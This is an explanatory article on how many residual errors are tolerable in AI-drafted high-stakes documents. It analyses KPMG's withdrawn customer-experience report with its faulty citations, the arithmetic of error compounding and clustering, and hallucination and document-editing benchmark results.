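# Tolerable Residual Error Rates for AI-Generated Work in High-Stakes Documents

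## What is a residual error, and when does it matter?

A residual error is an error that remains in a document after its makers have finished checking it and released it. Long documents have always contained some. Lawyers, doctors, auditors and officials rely on documents that other people wrote, and each profession has rules or habits that determine how many errors it accepts and of what kind. AI drafting has reopened the question of what to accept, because a language model can write a long, fluent document in minutes and get part of it wrong. The tolerable error rate is the highest residual error rate that the people responsible for a document accept for a stated kind of error. To set one, they must first decide what to count, and that decision can change the measured rate a great deal.

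*Total Experience* (2025) illustrates this. KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, published the report in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. The 46-page study of customer service in 16 countries and regions presents the results of about 80,000 interviews. It also includes short case studies, organised by country, of organisations that KPMG says use "agentic" AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The case studies rely on 45 endnotes.

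GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, checked all 45 references. According to its *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five point accurately to a real source. GPTZero judged 16 to be hallucinations, meaning references with parts that an AI model had probably invented or garbled. It was unsure about 12 more, mostly because a likely source exists under a different title, and could not trace the last 12 because the citations are too vague. Few of the references are entirely invented. Most often, they cite a real web page under an invented title, and many of these credit the page to the organisation it is about. One endnote names Transport for London as the author of a piece on "smart city transport integration", but the nearest match is a post on a small blog.

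GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding hallucinations, and its definition is broad enough to include a paraphrased title. However, Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI* reports that the Financial Times verified the inaccuracies separately and that four of the organisations in the case studies disputed what KPMG had written about them. It is less certain that AI caused the errors. GPTZero infers this from the pattern, since a person would be unlikely to paraphrase title after title or repeatedly mistake a subject for an author, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. A false statement counts as a residual error whoever drafted it.

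### What to count

An item is the smallest unit in a document that can be right or wrong, such as a factual claim, a citation, a figure, a data field or a spreadsheet cell. The per-item error rate is the share of items that are wrong. This rate depends on what counts as one item. A citation is one item if we only check whether it leads to its source, but three or four if we check details such as the author, title, publisher and year separately. The claim being cited is also an item, and it can be false even when the citation is correct.

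GPTZero published a verdict on each citation and, for the 33 it could trace, a second verdict on whether the source supports KPMG's claim. These verdicts yield six different error rates for the same 45 endnotes.

| Item | What counts as an error | Wrong | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | It does not point accurately to a real source | 40 | 45 | 89% |
| Citation | GPTZero judged it a hallucination | 16 | 45 | 36% |
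| Field in a traceable citation | Wrong title, author or date | about 47 | about 126 | 37% |
| Claim with a traceable citation | The source does not support it | 14 | 33 | 42% |
| Claim with a traceable citation | The source supports it only partly or not at all | 21 | 33 | 64% |
| Citation and claim together | Not shown to be sound on both counts | 44 | 45 | 98% |

The field count is approximate because it tallies the faults GPTZero noted beside each citation. The other rows follow directly from GPTZero's verdicts. Which of the six rates is right depends on its use. A librarian would want the first, and someone about to repeat KPMG's claims in a board paper would want the fourth or fifth. Both 36% and 98% come from real counts, so a vendor could quote the lower figure to make the document look better and a critic could quote the higher one.

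The two sets of verdicts also disagree in several cases. For six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations, the real source, once found, supports the claim. The Nike citation, for example, has the wrong title and author, but its substance is correct. The endnote for the Swiss bank UBS, one of the five that GPTZero accepted, correctly gives the title of a real article. But that article describes no agentic AI, and a UBS spokesperson told the Financial Times that KPMG's assertions were "factually incorrect". Someone who checked only whether the references exist would have accepted one of the worst claims in the document and rejected some sound ones.

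Defect density is the number of errors per unit of size, such as a page, a word or a line of code. It can be calculated without deciding how many items a document contains, but the result depends on how size is measured. The 14 unsupported claims in the KPMG report come to 0.3 per page over the whole report, but about 0.9 per page over the 16 pages of country case studies, where all of them appear. The 40 faulty citations are all on one page of endnotes. Repeated errors are also hard to count, because a wrong figure that appears on five pages could be one error or five. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for the Multidimensional Quality Metrics method of scoring translations, provides for a reduced count when the same error recurs in the same words.

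A person relying on a document often cares less about error rates than about whether that document is sound. The document failure probability is the chance that a document contains at least one error of a stated severity, and the clean-document rate is one minus that. The KPMG report, with fourteen false case studies, counts as a single failure, as it would have with only one. Estimating this probability requires a set of documents from the same process. If a firm issues 200 reports a year and 30 of them contain at least one false statement about a named company, its document failure probability for that kind of error is 15% and its clean-document rate is 85%. In a document with many items, even a low per-item error rate can produce a high probability of failure. The number of failures also depends on what counts as one document. KPMG's national firms issued near-identical editions with their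 own forewords and contact details, so one wrong sentence in the shared text could count as a single failure or as a failure in every edition.

### Severity

In all the figures so far, a wrong year counts the same as a false claim about a hospital. Assessors distinguish such errors by sorting them into severity classes. W3C defines severity by an error's effect on the usability of the text, on a scale from neutral to critical. Three classes are enough for most purposes, and the KPMG report has examples of each.

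A cosmetic error doesn't change the meaning. For example, no reader will misunderstand KPMG's statement that AI features strongly in "each countries approach" to customer experience.

A minor error misinforms without changing what a sensible reader would do. In the French case studies, KPMG wrote that the medical booking service Doctolib had over 80 million users and over 300,000 healthcare professionals. GPTZero found that Doctolib's own figures are 90 million and 500,000, and KPMG's numbers seem to date from 2022. The word "over" keeps KPMG's sentence technically true, and the outdated figures still show that Doctolib is very large.

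A critical error could by itself cause serious harm or make the document unfit for use. KPMG wrote that AI in the National Health Service in Greater Manchester predicts hospital readmissions, triages patients and automates referrals. The endnote cites an announcement about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer, and a spokesperson for the service told the Financial Times that the claim "doesn't really align" with it. A hospital elsewhere deciding whether to let software triage its patients could take KPMG's claim as proof that such software works. There is no report that any hospital did so. Whether an error is critical depends on what it could do, because people have to set the limit on errors before they know what happened.

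The severity of an error therefore depends on its context and cannot be judged from its type alone. In the scheme for institutional texts from Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, a punctuation error may be critical in a sensitive passage and trivial elsewhere. Al Sharou and Specia (2022) give examples of potentially catastrophic mistranslations that affect only a small detail, such as a number or currency in a contract, or the date or time of an appointment. Severity also depends on how the document is used. GPTZero's complaints about KPMG's report concern the case studies and a few other passages and do not concern the survey results, so a reader who wanted only the ranking of British retailers lost little. The report was unfit, however, for finding out which companies already run AI agents.

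Some assessors combine the number and severity of errors into a single score. In the Geneva scheme, each error receives penalty points according to its impact, and Transius matches the points per 1,000 words to quality levels. This severity-weighted defect density is useful for comparing translators, but many small errors can add up to the same score as one grave error, and a person signing a contract may not consider the two equivalent. A limit that counts only critical errors avoids this problem.

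### What is missing

Every error so far is an error of commission, meaning that the document says something wrong. An error of omission is something the document should say but doesn't. KPMG's case study of Verbund, Austria's leading electricity provider, contains both kinds. KPMG wrote that Verbund uses AI agents to shift power between solar, hydro and stored sources and to link households, smart appliances and electric vehicles. The closest source GPTZero could find is a press release in which Verbund's venture capital unit announces an investment in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up whose platform serves commercial and industrial customers. The AI agents and smart appliances are errors of commission, since the press release mentions neither. The case study also omits that the technology belongs to Qurrent and that Verbund is only an investor. Qurrent's name appears only in the endnote.

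Someone reading that case study would not notice that the start-up is missing, because the paragraph reads as complete without it. Similarly, a clinical note that omits the patient's penicillin allergy is dangerous even though every sentence in it may be true. A checker can test each statement in a document, but to find an omission they need something outside the document to compare it with, such as the source material, a recording of the consultation, a required form or personal knowledge of the case.

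Omission rates also need a different denominator from commission rates. A per-item rate for commissions divides the number of wrong items by the number of items present. For omissions, the denominator is the number of items that should be present, so someone must list those items independently before counting. GPTZero made no such list for the KPMG report, and few people who assess published documents do. When a reported error rate doesn't mention omissions, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked for them.

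### What makes a document high-stakes

The same error rate can be acceptable in one document and intolerable in another. A document is high-stakes when other people act on it, the harm from a wrong action is hard to reverse, and a mistake is hard to notice later. For example, a pharmacist dispenses the dose written on a prescription and the patient takes it, and neither may have any reason to suspect an error. A brainstorming memo can contain far more errors without doing harm, because its readers will debate its ideas before anyone acts on them.

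By these standards the KPMG report is somewhere in the middle. KPMG disclaimed the first condition on the back cover, warning that "No one should act on such information without appropriate professional advice". People relied on the report anyway, at least enough to repeat it. Months before the withdrawal, CXM's *KPMG's Customer Experience Excellence Report Highlights Global CX Trends* reproduced the passage on the British supplier Octopus Energy. GPTZero later faulted that passage for describing the company's Kraken platform as a household-level system. A Czech newspaper also picked up the report, and by June 2026 ChatGPT and Gemini were citing it in answers to users, according to GPTZero. KPMG could take down its own web pages but could not recall those copies, which is a mild form of irreversibility. Nothing suggests that anyone was harmed physically or financially.

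The report meets the last condition best. The AI Incident Database dates the report's publication to 28 October 2025 and GPTZero's findings to 12 June 2026, so the errors remained in a prominent document from a famous firm for seven and a half months. The organisations it described could have recognised the false claims at a glance. UBS did not say it would ask for a correction until someone had alerted it.

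### From errors made to errors released

A residual error is one that the drafter, human or machine, makes and that remains in the document after checking. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that a check finds. Suppose a draft has 200 items and 10 are wrong, a per-item error rate of 5%. A reviewer with a detection rate of 80% finds 8 of the errors and corrects them properly. Two errors remain, so the residual rate is 1%. A drafter who made only two errors would have released the same number without any review.

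To work out the residual error rate of AI-written work, one therefore needs to know how good the checking is as well as the error rate of the model's raw output. Counting the errors in a published document also doesn't show which step failed. KPMG told City AM that its guidelines require "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". GPTZero suspects that no human at the firm double-checked the citations, claims or sources. If that is right, the detection rate for those errors was zero and all of them reached the reader. Outsiders can't confirm this because they haven't seen the draft.

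A count of residual errors is usually a minimum, because it includes only the errors someone found after release. GPTZero did not try to verify every claim, and it found more errors in passages with no endnote. One was the claim that the airline Emirates has a mobile chatbot named Sara that can change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot assistant and cannot change bookings.

Checking also changes the mix of errors, because each kind of check removes only the mistakes it can detect. Every word in the erroneous phrase "each countries approach" is correctly spelt, so a basic spell-checker would pass it. A reviewer who checks only whether an endnote names a real organisation will miss an invented title attributed to that organisation. Mistakes that look right therefore make up a larger share of the errors that reach readers than of the errors in the draft.

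## How does a small error rate per item become a large chance of a flawed document?

A document is clean only if every item in it is right. Suppose that each item is wrong with probability p and that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one item makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each item is then right with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are right with probability (1 − p)^n. That is the clean-document rate, so the document failure probability is

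1 − (1 − p)^n

KPMG's report had 45 endnotes. If a report has 45 citations and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99^45, or about 36%. A longer report with 200 factual claims, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

A simpler formula, 1 − e^(−np), gives almost the same results. It is always slightly too low because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves. The formula depends only on np, the number of items multiplied by the error rate, so 200 items at 0.5% and 1,000 items at 0.1% have practically the same chance of failure. That chance passes one half when np reaches about 0.7. At an error rate of 1%, this takes only 69 items, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. *The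 Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at 99% accuracy per step, a process of 100 steps comes out entirely right 36.6% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time.

People who set limits need to invert the formula to find the highest acceptable per-item error rate. If F is the highest acceptable failure probability, that rate is 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n), which is roughly F/n when F is small. A 1% limit on the failure probability of a 200-item document therefore allows about one error in 20,000 items. A process that gets 99 items in 100 right would have to cut its error rate by a factor of 200 to meet that limit.

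### Expected errors and the chance of any error

The product np is also the expected number of errors, meaning the average over many such documents. With 200 items and an error rate of 1%, a document has two errors on average and an 87% chance of at least one. When np is very small, the expected number of errors and the chance of at least one error are nearly equal. For example, a document with 0.01 expected errors has just under a 1% chance of containing any.

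In a long document, lowering the error rate can greatly reduce the expected number of errors while barely changing the chance of at least one. If a 1,000-item document's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the expected number of errors falls from 10 to 5, but the chance of at least one error only falls from 99.996% to 99.3%. That halves the work for an editor who spends ten minutes on each correction, but it barely helps a lawyer who cannot file a brief with even one invented case in it.

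The expected number of errors is therefore the right measure when each error adds to the total harm, as with editing time or wrong billing codes. The chance of at least one error matters more when a single error does most of the damage. Another advantage of the expected number is that it doesn't depend on whether errors are independent. The average is still two errors per document however unevenly they fall, whereas the 87% figure assumes independence.

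### Items with different error rates

In most documents, the error rate varies from item to item. A model may almost always copy a date from a form correctly but often get a page reference wrong. If each item i has its own error rate p_i, the probability that the document has no errors is the product of all the (1 − p_i), and the probability that it has at least one is about 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of the rates.

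Suppose that 180 of a document's 200 items are easy, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 20 are hard, with a rate of 5%. The document has a 70% chance of containing at least one error. Making the easy items perfect would only reduce this to 64%, whereas halving the error rate on the hard ones would reduce it to 50%. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) applies a similar two-rate formula to long AI-written texts, with a few key decisions and many easy ones. If the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text, the chance of an error grows more slowly than a single average rate would suggest.

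The same method works for critical errors. The critical error rate is the error rate per item multiplied by the share of errors that are critical. If 1% of items are wrong and one error in 20 is critical, the critical error rate is 0.05%, and a 200-item document has a 9.5% chance of containing a critical error. Limiting that chance to 1% would allow about one error of any kind per 1,000 items, if one error in 20 is still critical.

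### When errors cluster

Errors in one document often share a cause, such as poor source material or a subject the AI model has little information about, while the next document may have neither problem. The beta-binomial model represents this by giving each document its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Within a document, each item has that probability of being wrong, independently of the other items.

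Two numbers, a and b, set the shape of the distribution. The mean error rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between any two items in the same document is 1/(a + b + 1). A correlation of 0 means every document has the same error rate, and a correlation of 1 means each document is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The clean-document rate is the product of (b + i)/(a + b + i) over all i from 0 to n − 1.

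Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan derive the same model in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* from an urn with *a* black balls and *b* white ones. Each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour, so drawing a colour makes it more likely to come up again. If each draw is an item and a black ball is an error, the urn shows how errors cluster. For a mean error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.05, *a* is 0.19 and *b* is 18.81. The first item has a 1% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the chance for the second rises to about 6%. If the first 100 items are all right, the chance for the next one falls to 0.16%.

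The table gives results for 200 items and a mean error rate of 1%, so every row averages two errors per document.

| Correlation within a document | Documents with at least one error | Average number of errors in a flawed document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 87% | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 37.5% | 5.3 |
| 0.20 | 15% | 13.3 |
| 1 | 1% | 200 |

A correlation of only 0.05 more than halves the share of flawed documents. It implies that error rates vary widely between documents, with about half below 0.1% and about 5% above 5%. The flawed documents are fewer but contain more errors on average, which makes them easier to catch. A spot check of 20 items would find an error in about 35% of the flawed documents, against 21% if errors were independent.

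Clustering raises the clean-document rate because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least as high as its value at the average. Suppose half of all 200-item documents have an error rate of 0 and half have a rate of 2%, for a mean of 1%. All of the first half and about 2% of the second half are clean, so 51% are clean overall. If every document had a rate of 1%, only 13% would be clean, because lowering the rate from 1% to 0 gains far more clean documents than raising it from 1% to 2% loses.

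A chip without spare parts works only if none of its components is faulty, so chip yield, the share of chips that work, corresponds to the clean-document rate. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, chip makers found as early as 1964 that the independence formula made "badly pessimistic predictions" for large chips, because faults cluster on the silicon wafer. They replaced it with a model that has a clustering parameter, typically between 0.3 and 7, where lower values mean more clustering. With an average of two faults per chip, the independence formula predicts a yield of 13.5%, while the clustered model predicts 17% to 54%, depending on the parameter. The document example with a correlation of 0.05 has an equivalent parameter of 0.19, so its errors are a little more clustered than chip faults at the low end of the typical parameter range.

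Whether AI errors cluster this much has to be measured. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) saw one model complete 72.7% of 20-part tasks, when 35% would be expected if errors were independent, but part of that gap arose because they did not grade every intermediate part. Anyone setting a limit should be careful about counting on clustering. With a correlation of 0.05, a 1% limit on the chance of an error in a 200-item document would allow about one error in 4,700 items instead of one in 20,000, but only if the correlation is that high in the documents at hand.

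The stricter figure of one error in 20,000 items needs no such evidence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives bounds that hold under any kind of dependence between errors. If each of n items has the same error rate p, the chance that the document contains at least one error is between p and np. For 200 items at a 1% error rate, these bounds are useless because they allow anything from 1% to 100%. At one error in 20,000, np is exactly 1%, so the document meets the limit regardless of how its errors are related.

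### Can clustering make clean documents rarer?

Some recent papers on AI reliability say that the true clean rate can be lower than the independence formula's. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) says this can happen "when errors cluster (one wrong assumption produces a cascade)", and that the rate can be higher when one correct step constrains many later ones. The paper is right that the formula is only a rough guide and that the rate can be higher, but its claim that clustering can lower the rate conflicts with Jensen's inequality.

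Their own example has ten items, each 90% likely to be right, so 35% of documents would be clean if errors were independent. If every error instead came from a single wrong assumption that ruined all ten items, that assumption would have to fail in one document out of ten for 10% of items to be wrong on average, and 90% of documents would be clean. If 10% is only the chance of an item going wrong by itself, and cascades add more errors, 35% of documents are still clean, because a cascade starts only after an item has gone wrong, when the document is already flawed. A cascade could lower that share only if the assumption behind it were a source of error that the 10% left out. The drop would then come from the uncounted errors, whether or not they clustered.

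In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) derive a formula in which positively correlated errors make complete success much rarer than independent errors would. A two-step example refutes it. If each step fails 10% of the time and the two always fail together, both succeed in 90% of runs, but the formula gives a maximum of 75%. The formula wrongly treats a wider spread in the number of errors as lowering the chance of having none. If the average stays the same, a wider spread leaves more runs with no errors. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) also claims that positive correlations "can only reduce the actual success rate", because an error at one step makes the next step harder. The next step may well be harder, but this doesn't lower the success rate, because the first error has already made the run a failure.

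Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the independence formula underestimates the chance that every item is right if each item's being right makes it more likely that all later items are right. The same kind of dependence does harm when a drafter and a checker share blind spots, because both miss the same errors. At a fixed average error rate, fewer documents are error-free than the formula predicts when errors are spread unusually evenly across documents. If every 100-item document had exactly one error, the average error rate would be 1% and no document would be error-free, whereas the formula would predict 37%.

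### Parallel items and chained steps

The citations in a list are parallel items, since a wrong year in one doesn't affect the others. The cells of a financial model are often chained, so if the first year's growth rate is wrong, every revenue figure that builds on it is wrong too.

For a chain of steps, p in the formula has to be the chance that a step goes wrong when every earlier step was right. Wang and colleagues write the general formula this way, as a product of the chances of getting past each step without a first error, and it holds whatever happens after that error. If p is 1% at every step, a chain of 200 steps is entirely right 13% of the time, the same as a document with 200 parallel items.

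If the first error spoils everything after it, an average of 114 of the 200 steps come out wrong, compared with two in the parallel case. Someone who counted errors in finished documents would then report a per-item error rate of 57%. With that rate, the independence formula would predict almost no clean documents, although 13% of them are clean. To avoid this mistake, a tester can give the model a sample of single steps with correct inputs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes doing this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, in which the correct input to every step is known in advance.

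The formula also ignores repairs. It gives the chance that no step goes wrong, but a drafter who corrects a mistake can still finish with a clean document. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which work is clean, contaminated or beyond repair. At each step, clean work has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and contaminated work has a 5% chance of moving beyond repair. Without repairs, the work has about a 5% chance of being clean after 100 steps. If contaminated work also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, this rises to about 60%. They chose these numbers for illustration, so the size of the effect in real documents could be quite different.

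It is not always obvious from the text whether items are chained. Biographical facts, at least, seem to behave almost like parallel items. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a false opening makes the rest of a biography less accurate. They changed the facts in the first sentence, such as the subject's date of birth, and had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, continue from there. The share of correct facts in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Over everything after the first sentence, the share was slightly higher with the false opening than with the original.

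### Items that become harder in a longer document

The formula overestimates the chance of an error-free document when p comes from a short test and the items in a long document are harder. If the test measures an error rate of 1% but the rate in a 200-item document is 1.5%, the chance that the document has no errors is 5%, not the predicted 13%. This can happen even if the errors don't cluster.

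Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's error rate rose with length when they asked it for biographies. About 5.5% of the facts were wrong in biographies of 100 words, 7.8% at 200 words and 9.5% at 500. In texts with 60 facts, the rise from 5.5% to 9.5% would cut the share with no errors from about 3% to about 0.3%. They attributed the rise mainly to the model using its best-known facts first, then less certain ones to fill the space. If so, a drafter who has to fill ten pages from two pages of knowledge will make more errors than tests of short answers suggest.

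Models can also become less accurate as their answers get longer, even when they have the knowledge they need. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, gave more than 50 models tasks such as multiplying matrices, where each part of a long answer has one correct value. They altered the earlier parts of answers to separate two effects. Earlier errors made later ones more likely, and length itself lowered accuracy, though only up to a point. Only the effect of length lowers the clean-document rate, because earlier errors affect only documents that are already flawed.

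Even a slow rise in the error rate per step can substantially increase the chance that a long chain contains an error. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles in which a model must keep track of an exact arrangement through many moves. In their fit for GPT-4o, the error rate starts at about 2% per step and rises by about 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The chance of an entirely correct chain falls to one half at 22 steps, compared with 34 if the rate stayed at 2%. They inferred these rates from overall accuracy at different depths rather than measuring them step by step, so another pattern of rising errors might fit the data equally well.

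The error rate doesn't always rise with length. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), the number of contradictions in AI-written stories grew roughly in proportion to their length, so the defect density stayed about the same. The error rate also depends on how a system divides the work. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* uses a separate model call for each move of the Towers of Hanoi, and its error rate per move barely changed as the puzzle grew. Each call in the long task closely resembled the calls in the test, so the p measured in the test still applied.

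## Do errors in AI-written documents compound as the arithmetic predicts?

Testing the independence formula on a set of documents requires three figures: the share of items that are wrong, the number of items per document, and the share of documents with at least one error. OpenAI has published all three for ChatGPT's answers. These answers are much shorter than a court filing or an audit, but the figures allow a direct comparison between the formula's prediction and the observed share of answers with an error.

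### Wrong claims and flawed answers

The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document released with GPT-5. OpenAI gave four models web access and prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another AI model, also with web access, then checked the answers for factual errors. The last column of the table applies the independence formula to OpenAI's reported claim figures.

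| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per answer | Answers with a major error | Answers with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 4.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 11.6% | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 22.0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 20.6% | 66% |

GPT-5 thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, made about 7.5 claims per answer, including incorrect ones. At an error rate of 4.5% per claim, the formula predicts that 29% of answers contain an error. OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8% of answers.

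Clustering could explain part of this gap, but the claim rate also includes minor errors, whereas the answer rate counts only major ones. If errors were independent and about one in seven were major, 4.8% of GPT-5 thinking's answers would contain a major error even without clustering. For the other three models, roughly one in five errors would have to be major to produce their answer rates without clustering. If instead every error were major, all of GPT-5 thinking's errors would have to fall in 4.8% of its answers, at about seven per flawed answer. Almost every claim in a typical flawed answer would then be wrong, which is hard to believe. The different definitions therefore probably account for much of the gap, but outsiders can't separate the two causes because OpenAI did not publish the share of errors that were major.

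The formula also treats every answer as having the average number of claims, but this matters less. If half the answers had 2 claims and half had 13, the prediction would fall only from 29% to 27%. The grading is a bigger source of doubt, because human reviewers agreed with the grading model on only 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find more real errors than the humans did.

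Four months later, OpenAI published a similar pair of error rates for GPT-5.2. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again defines them as the share of claims with a factual error and the share of answers with at least one major error, and presents the values in charts. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of answers, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking on the same test.

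GPT-5 Thinking's rate of wrong claims was about a quarter of what it had been in August, yet its rate of flawed answers was higher. OpenAI may have tested a later version of the model, but that alone would hardly explain both changes, so the prompts, the length of the answers or the grading must have changed as well. If errors were independent, a 1.1% rate of wrong claims would put an error in 8% of answers with 7.5 claims each, close to the 7.3% observed, and in 20% of answers with 20 claims each. The same two rates could therefore mean that errors hardly cluster in the same answers or that they cluster a great deal, depending on the number of claims per answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* explains the difference between the two rates by the fact that most responses contain many claims.

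Web access also changes the rates. In *GPT‑5.2*, the blogger stephenvantran (2025) relays a figure of 10.9% from the news site Mashable for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with a lower rate when the model could browse. A "hallucination rate" quoted for this model without the unit and conditions could therefore be anything from 0.8% to 10.9%.

By August 2026, OpenAI had removed the mismatch between minor and major errors. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) counts an answer as flawed if it contains any factual error. However, OpenAI now tests on prompts selected to provoke mistakes, including difficult medical, legal and financial ones, and warns that the rates don't describe ordinary use. It plots the error rates for claims and answers but gives only relative changes in the text. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on all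 three sets of prompts. That could be a fall in the claim rate from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. A document with 200 independent claims would almost certainly contain an error at a 4% rate, and would have a 55% chance of containing one at 0.4%.

The main hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has no error rate per claim to compare with the error rate per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test, which uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one, and found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how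 OpenAI ran its evaluations.

### Repeated edits to the same document

People also ask AI systems to revise long documents many times, and each revision can damage correct text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this damage with the DELEGATE-52 benchmark. It contains 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 professional domains, such as accounting, crystallography, subtitles and music notation.

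Such a test is difficult to score because the scorer has to know what the edited document should look like. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of edits that cancel out. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, and then, in a new session, merges the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. A program written for each domain compares the result with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not.

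Each run consists of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrects the document between edits. The main documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant material. Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 edits was 50%. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost 25% on average. Python programming was the only domain in which most models met the study's threshold for readiness, a score of at least 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 domains.

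Longer documents scored lower, and the gap grew with every edit. After two edits, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of 10,000. After 20 edits, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Irrelevant material also lowered scores. Without it, GPT 5.4 would have finished the main test at 77.8 instead of 71.5.

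Most individual documents did not decay slowly, although these averages make it look that way. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least ten points. This threshold measures how much content is damaged, not how much harm the damage could do. Critical failures were infrequent but accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Stronger models made about as many small errors as weaker ones, but their critical failures came later and less often.

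The critical failures also provide a test of whether errors are independent. The last column of this table shows how many runs would contain a critical failure after 20 edits if every round trip were as risky as the first.

| Model | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure after 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, at a constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% | 49% |
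| Claude 4.6 Opus | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% | 77% |
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 78% |

Fewer runs failed than a constant risk implies. In GPT 5.4's runs, 14% failed critically on the first round trip, but among those that had survived 14 edits, only about 5% did so on each further round trip. The test's design probably explains part of this drop. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeated edits that the surviving runs had already completed without a critical failure.

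The size of the loss may be out of date. OpenAI alone has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and scores rose quickly among the tested models, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. The main test also required models to write out each edited file in full. Four models with tools to read and write files and run code scored an average of 6 points lower, but Laban and colleagues gave them only a basic set-up and do not rule out that a better one would help.

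### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

The falling risk in DELEGATE-52 could mean that a model becomes more reliable after getting through the early edits, or that hard documents fail early and leave mostly easy ones. Researchers disagree over the same two explanations when they study how long AI agents can work before failing.

The debate began with data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR gives agents tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, and plots the agents' success rate against the time a person needs. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that a constant hazard fits METR's data well, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout the task (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task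 hazards of AI agents*).

If the hazard is constant, the independence formula applies to minutes instead of items. Each agent then has a half-life, and its chance of success halves each time the task grows by that length. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 25% on a four-hour task and 6% on an eight-hour one. It would reach 99% only on tasks of less than two minutes.

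Later analysts fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. One analysis estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In 2026 Ord abandoned his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

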